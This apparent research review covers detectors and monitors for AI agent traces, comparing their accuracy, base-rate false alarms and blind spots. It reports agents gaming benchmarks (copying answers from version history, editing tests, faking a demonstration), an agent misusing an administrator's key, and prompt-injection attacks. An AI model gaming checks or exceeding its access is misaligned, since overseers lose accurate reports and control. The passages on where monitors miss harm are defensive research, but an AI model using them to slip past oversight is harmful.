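Severe failures are easier to find in SHAD than they would be in an AI deployment, because more harmful failures tend to produce stronger signals. A server failure disrupts the rest of the system, so it changes many of the 171 quantities at once. Losing a single disk barely affects them, but it also does little harm because the storage system can work around it. With agents, the connection between harm and signal strength can be much weaker. An agent may delete the only copy of a database with a single successful call, while one stuck in a harmless loop may make thousands of calls.

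## Tests of anomaly detectors on single agent traces

Some researchers have built detectors for the traces of AI agents. Most label one run at a time as normal or anomalous, so they miss evidence spread over several runs. Of the 90 studies of agent logs that Wang and colleagues reviewed, only nine were about anomaly detection. Five of the nine looked for safety risks, two for failed tasks and two for both. Only four of the methods could work while an agent was still running.

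One of those four is LumiMAS (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025), a system for teams of cooperating agents. The nine do not include the detectors Trajectory Guard, TrajAD or TraceAegis, perhaps because the survey concentrated on major conferences and journals.

### From a raw trace to an alarm

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, describes a small neural network that checks whether an agent's steps suit its task and form a sensible sequence. In one example, an agent that helps a telecom customer checks roaming charges, adds international calling, upgrades a phone and transfers a landline. In the anomalous version, the agent also searches for new apps and looks up maintenance work on phone towers. The detector processes such a run as follows:

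1. A small embedding model converts the task into a list of 384 numbers and does the same for each step.
2. One part of the network compresses the task's list to 128 numbers.
3. Another part, a recurrent network, reads the steps in order and updates a summary of 128 numbers after each one.
4. The detector measures the distance between the task's numbers and the final summary. A large distance suggests that the steps do not suit the task.
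5. A decoder tries to reconstruct all the steps from the summary alone. A large error suggests that the sequence is unlike those in the training data.
6. If the resulting anomaly score is above a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

Advani trained the network on 5,752 good runs. In each round of training, it compared a task with its own steps and with the steps of 15 other tasks. For each comparison, the penalty was:

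penalty = max(0, distance to own steps − distance to other steps + 1)

If a task is 0.4 away from its own steps and 2.0 away from another task's steps, the penalty is 0. If the other task's steps are only 0.9 away, the penalty is 0.5, and training pushes the task and those steps further apart. Training minimises the sum of this penalty and half the reconstruction error.

The network is not trained on bad runs, but the alarm threshold depends on them. Advani asked GPT-5 to insert into good runs one to three steps that were plausible in form but wrong for the task. Advani then chose the threshold with the highest F1 on a validation set in which half of the runs contained such errors.

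On new runs with planted errors, Trajectory Guard had an F1 of 0.88 for customer-service tasks written in plain language and 0.94 for sequences of structured tool calls. Standard detectors given the average of the steps' embeddings reached 0.69 at best, because averaging dilutes the effect of a wrong step. On the validation set, Trajectory Guard's F1 was 0.92 with both parts of its score, 0.82 with only the comparison between task and steps, and 0.75 with only the reconstruction.

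Trajectory Guard took 32 milliseconds to score a run on a GPU and 161 on a CPU. Gemini Flash 1.5, a language model used as a judge, had a slightly higher F1 across both kinds of task (0.95 compared with 0.92) but took 603 milliseconds. These times are for scoring a complete list of steps. An alarm could stop the agent before it acts if the list is a plan, but the harm may already have happened if the list is a record of completed actions.

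Trajectory Guard has more difficulty with longer runs because it summarizes every run in 128 numbers, regardless of length. F1 fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of 11 or more. Advani found that long but valid runs tend to have large reconstruction errors, which cause false alarms. Coding agents' traces can be far longer, so the problem could be much worse in deployment.

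### Other ways to learn what is normal

LumiMAS also learns from good runs and raises an alarm when it reconstructs a new run badly. One network receives measurements of each agent's activity, such as its running time, the number of tokens it used and how often it called tools. Another receives embeddings of everything the agents' language models wrote, and a third combines compressed versions of both inputs. Solomon and colleagues collected more than 2,000 good runs for each application they tested. Like Advani, they chose the alarm threshold on a validation set in which half the runs had failures.

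*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) instead turns normal traces into explicit rules. It reads only the agent's tool calls, with their inputs, results and order, so an operator can use it without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. The paper's main example is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. The agent first looks up valid symptom keywords, then asks for recommended departments, and then gets a checklist from each department.

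TraceAegis infers from normal traces which tools must come before others. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety may need both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent can contact them in either order, so TraceAegis splits the run into two units, one for each department. A language model then summarises the circumstances in which each unit occurs, for example that patients with knee or arm pain go to orthopaedics. For a new run, TraceAegis first checks whether its units have occurred before. If they have, a language model checks whether the new run's circumstances fit the summaries.

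These rules are easier for people to inspect than a neural network's reconstruction error. However, TraceAegis never discards an ordering it has learned, so if the supposedly normal traces include an incident, the same sequence of tools could later pass the first check. The second check is also lenient, because its instructions allow a match if at least one item in each set of circumstances is similar, even if there are extra items. An agent that sent a report to the right person and also to a stranger might therefore pass.

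TrajAD is the only one of the four detectors that learns directly from labelled failures. To build it, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with four billion parameters to read an agent's reasoning, actions and results, decide whether the run is anomalous, and name the first wrong step. They made 31,742 bad runs by changing one step in a good run and asking a language model to continue from there as if the error had happened. They paired each bad run with the original, then reserved 10% of the data for testing.

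In use, TrajAD checks a run at fixed intervals. If it finds an error, the agent returns to the state before the wrong step and tries again. This could save a lot of time when the agent has made a mistake in a calculation, but it can't undo an action such as sending an email.

Supervised training raised the share of bad runs that the language model found from 69% to 82%. TrajAD also outperformed the model without this training on tasks in simulated physical environments, a domain the researchers had left out of the training data. However, those tests used the same three categories of planted error as the training data, so they do not show whether TrajAD would detect a new kind of failure.

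### Accuracy at a realistic base rate

The table compares the main results. The delay is the time needed to compute a verdict.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | About 5% (implied) | 32 ms |
| TrajAD | 0.83 | 0.82 | About 17% (implied) | Not reported |
| TraceAegis, hospital agent | 0.97 | 0.96 | About 3% (implied) | Not reported |
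| TraceAegis, purchasing agent | 0.93 | 0.93 | About 7% (implied) | Not reported |
| LumiMAS, average | 0.75 | 0.77 | 27% | 57 ms |

Only the LumiMAS paper reports a false-positive rate, but the other rates can be calculated from the published figures. Trajectory Guard's main test used 1,000 good runs and 836 with planted errors. Its recall of 0.91 means it caught about 761 of the bad runs, and its precision of 0.94 implies about 49 false alarms, or 5% of the good runs. The rate for TrajAD rests on the assumption that its precision and recall both refer to the bad runs, which made up half of the test data.

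The TraceAegis results are consistent with a test of 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs per agent. The table shows results with DeepSeek-V3 as the underlying language model, but results depend heavily on the model used. With the smaller Gemma 3, the implied false-positive rate for the hospital agent was 36%.

These precision figures are high because about half of the test runs were bad. If Trajectory Guard performed as well on the million sessions in the earlier example, 5 of which are incidents, it would catch 4 or 5 incidents and raise about 49,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 11,000 would be real, so precision would fall from 94% to 0.009%. Even if one session in 1,000 were an incident, precision would be less than 2%.

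Part of the problem is the threshold, which Advani chose to maximize F1 on balanced data, where catching more errors is worth some false alarms. A deployment with rare incidents would need a much stricter threshold, and the published results do not show how many errors the detector would still catch. Replacing the detector with a language model would not solve the problem either, since the results for Gemini Flash 1.5 imply false alarms on about 6% of good runs.

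Trajectory Guard could still be useful as a first filter. It could score a million runs in about nine hours on one graphics chip and pass 5% of them to a model that needs more compute. LumiMAS already has a second stage, in which a language model examines each alarm and can classify the run as harmless. This stage reduced the false-positive rate by about 60% on average, but reducing a 27% rate by that much would still leave about 107,000 false alarms in a million sessions.

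None of these tests was large enough to demonstrate the accuracy that rare incidents require. By the rule of three, a detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 good runs could still have a false-positive rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms in a million sessions. LumiMAS had only 100 good runs in each test, so even with no false alarms, the rate could still have been 3%. About half of the alarms in the example would be real if the rate were 4 in a million. To show that the rate is no higher than that, researchers would need about 750,000 good runs without a false alarm.

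### Why a bad run can have an ordinary shape

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, makes a stronger claim in the description of a conference talk. Its researchers looked at how many tools an agent called, in what order and how varied the calls were, without reading the agent's reasoning. They built a baseline from clean runs and flagged runs that departed from it. Across 656 runs with three Claude models, the company says, the method identified misbehaviour with 100% precision on well-defined tasks but failed on vague ones. It also says that 30% of misaligned runs looked completely normal until the researchers compared the agents' outputs.

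The company's description omits how many of the 656 runs were misaligned and how the researchers decided which ones were. A detector with perfect precision can still miss many bad runs, and 656 runs are too few to rule out thousands of false alarms in a million sessions.

Still, detectors plausibly work better on well-defined tasks than on vague ones. If an agent files expense reports and its clean runs always use five to seven tool calls, a run with 20 calls stands out. But clean runs of an agent told to "improve this software" might use anywhere from 10 to 200 calls, in many different orders, so a harmful run can easily fall within that range.

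Even on a well-defined task, a harmful run can differ from a normal one only in its tool arguments, for example if an agent emails a summary of a customer's file to a stranger instead of the customer. Comparing the run's output with a correct output for the same task would reveal the difference, but operators seldom have a correct output for live requests.

TraceAegis tested this kind of failure with 150 abnormal runs for each agent, all with tool orders that had occurred in normal traces. In some runs the agent sent a patient with back pain to psychiatry, and in others it sent a request for a service to the division that buys equipment. The language model GPT-OSS-120B found 13 of the 150 abnormal purchasing runs by itself, and 130 with TraceAegis's rules about which requests belong to which division. Tool arguments can therefore reveal failures that tool order does not, at least when normal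 behaviour is regular enough to summarise in rules.

LumiMAS's results show a similar contrast between failures that change an agent's activity and those that mainly change the content. The table gives the results for its combined network.

| Planted failure | Method | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious web page | Lures the agent into following links repeatedly | 94% | 6% |
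| Malicious user prompts | Cause formatting errors, add false information or set a hidden trigger | 84% | 24% |
| Hallucination | Questions that tend to produce false answers | 65% | 12% |
| Bias | Questions about stereotypes | 65% | 33% |
| Poisoned database | Supplies the agents with false information | 61% | 65% |

The detector worked best on the malicious web page, which sent the agent into a long, repetitive search. When Solomon and colleagues poisoned a database, the agents apparently kept working much as usual with false information, and the detector flagged good runs slightly more often than bad ones. The network that used only text did better, catching 71% of bad runs and wrongly flagging 28% of good ones. For bias, a language model that read the agents' inputs and outputs caught 93% of bad runs and wrongly flagged 11% of good ones.

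### Whether planted errors resemble severe incidents

Most of the errors in these tests are mild. About a third of TrajAD's bad runs complete the task but take unnecessary steps, such as cleaning the same object twice. Many of the errors in Trajectory Guard are steps that don't fit the task, such as closing a music app while looking for songs, although GPT-5 also inserted some dangerous ones, including deleting a file at a risky location. Like most log benchmarks, none of the four main tests graded failures by severity.

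Loops and irrelevant steps also change a trace more than many severe incidents would. In the earlier example of an agent that finds an administrator's key and uses it to finish a maintenance task, every step serves the task. Trajectory Guard detects steps that do not suit the task, so it could easily give this run a low score. TrajAD might catch it if the agent's reasoning mentioned that it lacked permission, but none of its three error categories covers an agent that succeeds by unauthorised means.

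The attacks used to test TraceAegis are closer to severe incidents. Some of the hospital agent's bad runs involved hidden instructions in a tool's results or searches for sensitive files. The researchers also worked with a technology company whose security team attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one attack, a configuration file contained hidden instructions that made the agent write its report before it had finished testing. In another, the agent ran a script that opened an outside connection instead of retrieving code from a normal address. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such anomalies (94%).

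That result is encouraging because the company used this agent in its actual work, although the attacks took place in a sandbox. But the agent followed a fixed five-stage workflow, and the researchers designed these attacks to disrupt that workflow, which is what TraceAegis checks. They do not report how many false alarms TraceAegis raised on the company's normal runs.

Trajectory Guard also caught failures that GPT-5 had not planted, flagging 86% of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. But neither set contained any good runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%, as two of the language models in the comparison did on the second set. The network had also not been trained on good runs from either source, so it may have reacted to unfamiliar tasks or formats as much as to the failures.

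Planted errors can also leave clues that real failures would not. Advani acknowledges that using GPT-5 to create the errors risks circular results. Because GPT-5 added steps to good runs, the bad runs tended to be longer, and the comparison did not include a detector that used only length. TrajAD reports that language models could often guess the number of the wrong step without identifying what was wrong with it, so it adds a stricter measure that also compares the model's description of the error with the correct one. By this measure, the TrajAD model succeeded on 54% of runs, while the untrained models stayed below 10%.

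*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets formal conditions for using planted errors as evidence. Among other things, the error must correspond to a documented kind of failure, a person must confirm that it is realistic, and no simple rule may be able to find it from traces left by the planting process. The paper's own data failed the last of these conditions. Zhao and colleagues had planted errors by altering records of which earlier file operation each step depended on. In the original runs, each operation was linked to the previous one on the same file, and the alteration always broke such a link. A rule that looked for broken links therefore found all 188 planted errors with no false alarms. Because of this, Zhao and colleagues treated their results on these data as a check of how detectors work, not as evidence that detectors catch real failures.

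CatchBench also tested detectors on real outcomes, using 376 coding-agent runs from SWE-Gym and 660 customer-service runs from tau-bench. The baseline, a simple model that used only a run's size and event counts, had an AUROC of 0.66 on SWE-Gym and 0.62 on tau-bench. According to CatchBench's documentation, five standard unsupervised detectors all scored below the baseline on both collections, with AUROCs between 0.32 and 0.63 on SWE-Gym. An AUROC of 0.32 means that the detector usually rated successful runs as more unusual than failed ones.

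Some detectors did better, including one that analyses the network of dependencies between steps. It reached 0.85 on SWE-Gym, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only runs of the same size. On tau-bench, no method exceeded 0.67, and none reached 0.70, the level Zhao and colleagues had set for a useful early warning, at any point during a run.

These scores are far below those on planted errors, but the comparison is not entirely fair to unsupervised detectors. At least half of the runs in both collections had failed, so failure was not unusual. The failures were also unsuccessful tasks rather than severe incidents. An agent can fail to fix a bug without harming anyone, or complete its task after deleting a database to free up disk space.

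### The missing test of the matrix profile

A search found no published tests of the matrix profile on agent logs. Wang and colleagues do not describe any of their nine anomaly-detection studies as using it. The closest method is the loop detector mentioned earlier, which partly resembles a motif search because it looks for repeated calls with similar content. The evidence that discords reveal rare anomalies therefore still comes from sensors, machines and medical recordings.

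The closest indirect evidence comes from CatchBench, where one of the five standard detectors, KNN, scores each run by its distance to its nearest neighbours. A discord search uses the same principle but compares windows instead of whole runs. KNN did worse than the simple size baseline on both collections. This is discouraging, but KNN received only summary features of each run. A matrix profile would preserve the order of events within a window, so it might find a short unusual sequence that the summary features miss.

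Existing collections of agent traces are not well suited to a direct test. Normal runs in the TraceAegis data average fewer than five tool calls for the hospital agent and nine for the purchasing agent. A run of five calls contains only two windows of four calls, and they overlap, so a search within the run would have nothing to compare. Researchers could compare each window with those from other runs with an AB-join, or test the method on coding agents that work for hours. Either test would need a distance measure that accounts for tool arguments as well as tool names.

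## Searches across large collections of traces

A detector that scores one run at a time can't detect that 16 other runs contain the same mistake. Several research groups have built tools that search a collection of traces for patterns shared across runs. Most use a language model to describe each run or action, then group or compare the descriptions.

### Sorting known failures into kinds

Robots produce far more video than engineers can watch. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, wrote a program that sorts recordings of robot failures into kinds without a list of kinds to start from. It works as follows:

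1. Starting at the moment of failure and moving both backwards and forwards, it keeps a camera frame only if it differs enough from the last frame kept.
2. A model that reads both images and text describes the scene and suggests a cause of the failure.
3. A language model sorts the explanations into groups, each with a name, a description and keywords. It does this several times with differently worded instructions, then merges the results into one list.
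4. The model assigns each recording to the groups that fit it and flags recordings that fit none as outliers.

Sorting failures by cause groups together some that look different on camera, such as a pot dropped in one kitchen and an egg dropped in another.

In one test, the program sorted failed kitchen tasks for which experts had already defined eight kinds of failure. Its merged list scored 1.0 for coverage of the eight kinds, compared with 0.90 for an average single round of sorting and 0.63 for BERTopic, a standard program that groups texts by topic. The explanations of individual failures were less reliable. When a language model compared them with the experts' explanations, 76% agreed for simulated robots and 57% for real ones. These errors matter less when a failure recurs. If 30 out of 40 dropped objects are explained correctly, "dropped objects" will still appear on the list, but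 a failure recorded only once may be left off if its explanation is wrong.

Gupta and colleagues also sorted 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses into a list of failure types. Some were common, such as rear-end collisions, and others were rarer, such as failures caused by poor visibility. Giving the list to a model that detects imminent crashes raised its F1 from 54% to 71%. For a robot that navigates offices, they collected extra training data in places similar to those where it was known to fail. This cut the failure rate from 46% to 18%, compared with 34% when the same amount of data was collected evenly.

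The method is unsupervised in that nobody defines the kinds of failure, but someone must first supply recordings of failures. The equivalent for AI agents would be a list of runs that crashed or drew complaints. That list would not include a run in which an agent finished its task with a stolen key. The outlier flag is the part of the method most relevant to rare incidents. Gupta and colleagues suggest that outliers may be rare or new failures, but they did not test how often this is true.

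### Proposing patterns and then counting them

*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that every run has failed. The system, built at the data company Scale AI, takes a collection of traces and an open question about the agent's behaviour. AI agents called scouts each read a sample, typically 50 to 200 traces, and propose patterns. Other agents, called investigators, each test one pattern on all or a large part of the collection, estimate how common it is, and quote at least eight traces as evidence. A coordinating agent decides what to examine next and writes the report.

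Searching across many traces can reveal failures that produce no error message. In one collection of answers to difficult exam questions, 112 wrong answers came from runs in which the agent had used Python. According to the system, the code in 94 of these runs ran normally but implemented the wrong mathematics. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Chatrath and Xue, 2026), a company post about the same system, describes 17 failed spreadsheet runs in which the agent tried to solve a problem by changing the same Excel setting. The repetition shows a habit that engineers can correct, even though each attempt looks like a reasonable guess on its own.

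The researchers compared the system's reports with those of four simpler methods, which looked for words and events that were more common in failed runs, or applied significance tests and clustering to 40 to 60 features of each run. Language-model judges preferred the system's report in all 48 comparisons. But the same judges usually preferred reports with unsupported findings to versions with those findings removed, so their preferences are weak evidence of accuracy.

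A trial with twelve engineers is more convincing. They had 90 minutes to improve a spreadsheet agent with a success rate of 27%. The average rose to 57% for the six who received the system's report and 43% for the six who received one from a simpler team of AI agents. On a harder set of professional tasks, the groups differed by only two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Everyone in a group read the same report, so part of the difference between groups may come from those particular reports rather than the systems that produced them.

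The collections contained only 236 to 296 traces, and a report on the longest traces cost about $174. If a collection contains one incident, a scout reading 200 traces would have an 80% chance of encountering it among 250 traces, but only a 0.02% chance among a million. Scouts can also search by keyword or meaning, but they need some idea of what to look for.

Manglik and colleagues report that an agent that was supposed to research the answer to a factual question instead found the benchmark's own data online and copied the answer. This behaviour was too uncommon to noticeably affect average accuracy.

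### Comparing groups of runs

Hodoscope is a tool for finding misbehaviour that nobody has defined beforehand. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, built it on the assumption that misbehaviour is often more common in one group of runs than in another. The groups might be different models on the same tasks, or the same model on different tasks. The tool works as follows:

1. It splits every run into single actions, mostly tool calls.
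2. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the apparent reason. It leaves out file names and other details of the task, so that reading a source file produces much the same summary in any project.
3. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, and a method called t-SNE arranges the actions on a flat map with similar ones close together.
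4. For each group, the tool estimates how densely its actions cover each part of the map. It then subtracts the average density of the other groups. The result is high where the group does something that the others seldom do.
5. It ranks the group's actions for a person to review, using the score

score = weight × distance to the nearest action already chosen

The weight runs from 0 to 1 and increases with the density difference. An action's score is its weight multiplied by its distance from the nearest action already chosen. For example, an action in the group's most distinctive region, with a weight of 1 and a distance of 0.5, scores 0.5. An action in a region that all groups use equally has a weight of 0.1, so even at a distance of 3 it scores only 0.3 and is chosen later. Including distance in the score keeps the reviewer from reading 50 near-identical actions in a row.

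The researchers tried Hodoscope on about 63,000 actions from three sources. Commit0 is a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from real software projects. When they compared 15 models on it, the map showed a cluster of actions in which MiniMax-M2.5 looked through a project's version history. The benchmark's designers had left the original code there, and the model was copying it. Nobody had reported this flaw before. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 percentage points each.

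The other two tests were rediscoveries of known problems. In the second test, the researchers compared GPT-5's actions on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, with its actions on the original, solvable tasks. In the third, they compared iQuest-Coder's runs on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, with those of four other models. A faulty set-up had allowed iQuest-Coder to look up future fixes.

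To measure how much reading each discovery required, they defined a strict rule for recognising clear misbehaviour and recorded where the first action that met it appeared in the ranking. The table gives averages over ten trials, each using a random half of the actions.

| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour as a share of the group's actions | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
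| **Position of first confirmed case** | | | |
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Distance alone | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Outliers from the other groups' clusters | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

On ImpossibleBench, a reviewer who followed Hodoscope's ranking would find a confirmed case at the fourth action, compared with the 91st in random order. Most of this advantage comes from the comparison between groups. That comparison made little difference in the other two tests, where the misbehaviour made up a larger share of the group's actions.

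### Why distance alone did worse than chance

Farthest-point sampling, which uses distance alone, repeatedly picks the action farthest from all those already chosen. On average it found the first case later than random order in all three tests, although its results varied widely between trials. This is probably because the misbehaving actions resembled one another and lay close together on the map. Random order samples a cluster in proportion to the number of actions in it, but farthest-point sampling spreads its choices evenly over the map, so it picks no more often from a crowded region than from an almost empty one of the same size.

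Any method that looks for outliers can miss misbehaviour that recurs in similar forms. ImpossibleBench contained 297 edits to test files that met the rule for misbehaviour. If these edits are close neighbours, none of them is isolated, and a search for isolated actions would rank harmless oddities above them all. The twin-freak problem has the same cause, since two similar anomalies are close neighbours and neither appears isolated.

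However, farthest-point sampling ranks actions by their distance from those already chosen, so it moves into crowded regions once it has covered the edges of the map. A discord search ranks each window by the distance to its nearest neighbour, regardless of what the reviewer has already read, and would leave a tight cluster until nearly last. It also compares windows, whereas farthest-point sampling compares single actions on a flat map that distorts distances. The Hodoscope results therefore do not show how discords would perform on agent traces, but they give a reason to expect poor results for repeated misbehaviour. A left-discord search might do better, since the first edit to a test file would have no earlier match.

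A more sophisticated outlier method had mixed results. The researchers grouped the other models' actions with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, and ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they fitted any of those clusters. They gave the method an advantage by choosing the cluster size that worked best in each test, which required knowing the answers. It beat random order on Commit0 and ImpossibleBench, but on iQuest-Coder it took 87 actions to reach the first case. Zhong and colleagues explain that the method cannot distinguish a one-off unusual action from a habit peculiar to one model. Hodoscope favours such habits, which helped in these tests but would be a disadvantage in a search for a one-off incident.

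### What Hodoscope needs in order to work

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in only one or a few runs may not form a visible cluster, and that the tool loses much of its advantage if the misbehaviour is equally common in every group. An operator could compare the week before an update with the week after, which should work well for failures that the update introduced but would not reveal a fault that both versions share.

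The summaries leave out names, so they can hide an incident in the same way that log templates do. They are still a sensible choice for finding habits, since the first case in the iQuest-Coder test fell from position 3 to 31 without them. Reviewers can click on an action to read the original text, but the ranking may not give them a reason to.

A person makes the final judgement because language models can overlook misbehaviour that they have not been told about. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which iQuest-Coder looked up the correct fix in the version history, Claude described the action as routine. It recognised the problem as soon as they explained the trick.

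Reviewers can also use what they find to improve the instructions given to automated checkers. The researchers added six examples found with Hodoscope to the instructions of models that check whole runs for cheating. This raised GPT-4o-mini's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.68 but lowered the AUROC of GPT-5.4-mini, a much stronger checker, from 0.97 to 0.93. The examples may have made the stronger model more likely to miss other kinds of cheating.

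### Finding sets of traces that break a rule

Some harm is visible only when several traces are read together. A person might divide a dangerous task into requests that each look innocent, then combine the answers. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, presents Meerkat, a system designed to find sets of traces that jointly break a rule. Meerkat converts each trace into an embedding and sorts the traces into a hierarchy of clusters. It then gives an AI agent the traces, the clusters and the rule, written in ordinary language. The agent looks through the clusters, opens promising traces, proposes sets that violate the rule, and scores each trace by how likely it is to belong to such a set.

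For the main test, the researchers built collections that each contained one task divided across six traces. They added harmless traces to bring the totals to about 120 or 600, so harmful traces made up about 5% of the smaller collections and 1% of the larger ones.

The table shows average precision, which is higher when harmful traces rank nearer the top. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of harmful traces, about 0.05 or 0.01 here. The unguided agent received no clusters. The Bayesian monitor combines evidence from several traces, while the single-trace monitor reads each trace separately.

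| Task and dilution | Model | Meerkat | Unguided agent | Bayesian monitor | Single-trace monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, 20 times | Qwen3.5 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Cyber, 20 times | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Cyber, 100 times | Qwen3.5 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Cyber, 100 times | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.05 | – |
| Biology, 20 times | Qwen3.5 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
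| Biology, 20 times | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | – |
| Biology, 100 times | Qwen3.5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Biology, 100 times | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | – |

In Stein and colleagues' detailed results, Meerkat had the highest score in only four of the eight rows, and in two of those its lead was about 0.02 or less. The unguided agent clearly beat it in two other rows. These results do not support the researchers' claim that Meerkat outperforms both monitors and unguided agents in all settings. The results do show that reading traces together helps, since the single-trace monitor was far behind wherever the researchers reported its score.

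With Qwen3.5, Meerkat's average precision on cyber tasks fell from 0.84 to 0.10 when the number of harmless traces increased fivefold. That was still about ten times better than a random ranking, but a reviewer would have to read many harmless traces to find the six harmful ones.

The effect was less consistent when a single trace contained all the evidence. The researchers also built collections of 10 to 100 traces in which a few agents had cheated on coding tasks. On ImpossibleBench, Meerkat with Qwen3.5 scored 0.82 in collections of 10 traces and 0.89 in collections of 100, compared with 0.64 and 0.79 for the single-trace monitor. On TRACE, another set of cheating agents, the two methods scored almost the same, and both fell from 0.76 to about 0.5 as the collections grew. Unauthorised use of a key normally leaves its evidence in one trace, so these results suggest that Meerkat would have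 little advantage over a monitor that reads every trace.

More computation improved Meerkat's chance of success on a hard case, a cyber collection at 100 times dilution. Meerkat ran ten times with GPT-5.4 at each of four levels of reasoning effort, and a run counted as successful if its ranking was better than chance. One run in ten succeeded at the lowest level and five in ten at the highest, which used 13 times as many reasoning tokens. Most runs either failed completely or did fairly well. An operator could repeat the search several times, but without labels it would be hard to tell which of the conflicting answers to trust.

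### Cheating in real benchmark runs

Stein and colleagues also used Meerkat on runs that people had submitted to public benchmarks or collected in earlier studies. In March 2026, the top submission to Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, had a pass rate of 81.8%. Meerkat searched the submission's 364 successful traces and found that, on two tasks, the software around the model had given it a file containing the correct answer. The researchers confirmed nine such traces. Another 101 traces mentioned files of the same kind, many of which seemed to contain only ordinary guidance. When the researchers replaced the results of all 110 traces with those of the next-best submission that used the same model, the pass rate fell to 71.7%, which would have put the top submission in 14th place.

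On CyBench, a set of security exercises, Meerkat found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%), about four times the rate that earlier audits had estimated. On BountyBench, which tests whether agents can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, it found that one agent could not get the real program to work and built a fake demonstration that passed the automatic check.

These finds are good evidence that Meerkat works on real traces, because the researchers checked them by hand and nobody had planted them. The collections have no complete labels, so we don't know how many cases it missed. The BountyBench case is unusual among these results because it is a single incident. It came from nine collections of 3 to 32 traces each, so a team could have read them all.

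Meerkat needs someone to state the rule, so it is not fully unsupervised. In the tests on cheating, the rule prohibited agents from exploiting shortcuts and gave examples, such as deleting tests or writing special code to recognise them. With this rule, the searching agent can still discover new ways of cheating, but it won't necessarily report a privacy leak. A broader rule, such as "no agent causes serious harm", would cover more incidents but give the searching agent much less guidance on where to look. Hodoscope needs a comparison group instead of a rule.

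### Monitoring many accounts at once

Meerkat searches traces after they have been collected, when the harm may already have happened. In 2026, researchers tested a monitor that groups related activity from many user accounts as it arrives. It adds up weak signs of misuse within each group and calls a language model only when the combined signs are strong enough. In large-scale simulated traffic, it caught misuse spread over several accounts 30% earlier than standard monitors, which judge each agent's activity separately. It added almost no delay to about 99% of ordinary traffic.

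The advantage persisted but narrowed as harmless traffic grew very large. This matches the direction of Meerkat's results and of the dilution law for averages, although neither system relies on a simple average. Clustering can slow the loss by keeping related traces together, so the monitor compares them with only a small part of the traffic. But as traffic grows, the clusters also fill with harmless traces on the same subject, such as legitimate questions about computer security.

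### Single incidents in a large log

The lowest share of harmful material in the labelled tests of Hodoscope and Meerkat was about 1%. The share in the running example, 5 incidents in a million sessions, is about 2,000 times smaller, and no published result shows how either tool would perform at that rate.

In the earlier example, an agent uses an administrator's key without permission in one of 100,000 weekly maintenance runs. Eight scouts that each read 200 traces at random would have at most a 1.6% chance of opening that run. With 50 actions in each run, Hodoscope would have to map five million actions, and one unusual action would hardly change the density anywhere. The mapping would cost about $15,000 a week at the rate Zhong and colleagues paid for summaries and embeddings, though cheaper models would reduce the bill. Meerkat might find the run if its rule mentioned credentials and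 its agent opened the right cluster, but an operator who had thought of that rule could apply it directly to every run.

Incidents are much easier to find if the same thing happens repeatedly. Suppose an update makes agents search for keys whenever they lack access, and 300 of the next week's runs, or 0.3%, do so. Error counts would miss them, but a comparison with the week before the update could reveal a cluster of actions that hardly existed previously, and the reviewer would need to open only a few of them. If one agent instead copied a key into a shared file and another used it a day later, the two traces might not look alarming separately, but a search for sets of traces could connect them.

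These tools can also help after someone finds a single incident by other means. Hodoscope lets a reviewer search all actions for a phrase and inspect nearby actions on the map, and scouts can search a collection by meaning. An investigator who knows about one misused key can look for similar runs that nobody noticed at the time, if the operator kept the logs.

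## Monitoring systems in live use

Unlike most researchers who test a detector, companies that monitor live agents seldom know even roughly how many bad runs their data contain, so they mostly publish descriptions of their systems, examples of what they found, and sometimes counts of alarms. Nearly all of this information comes from the companies themselves, several of which sell the systems they describe.

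### A cheap first pass over all traffic

In 2026, Google introduced Agent Anomaly Detection, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* describes as a combination of statistical models and a language model that acts as a judge. In September 2026 it was in private preview, so customers had to apply for access. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, it has three layers:

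1. Fast statistical models and small machine-learning models look for outliers and thin out the ordinary traffic.
2. A language model reads the sessions that the first layer flagged, gives a verdict and explains it.
3. A closer analysis examines individual tool calls and the history of their parameters.

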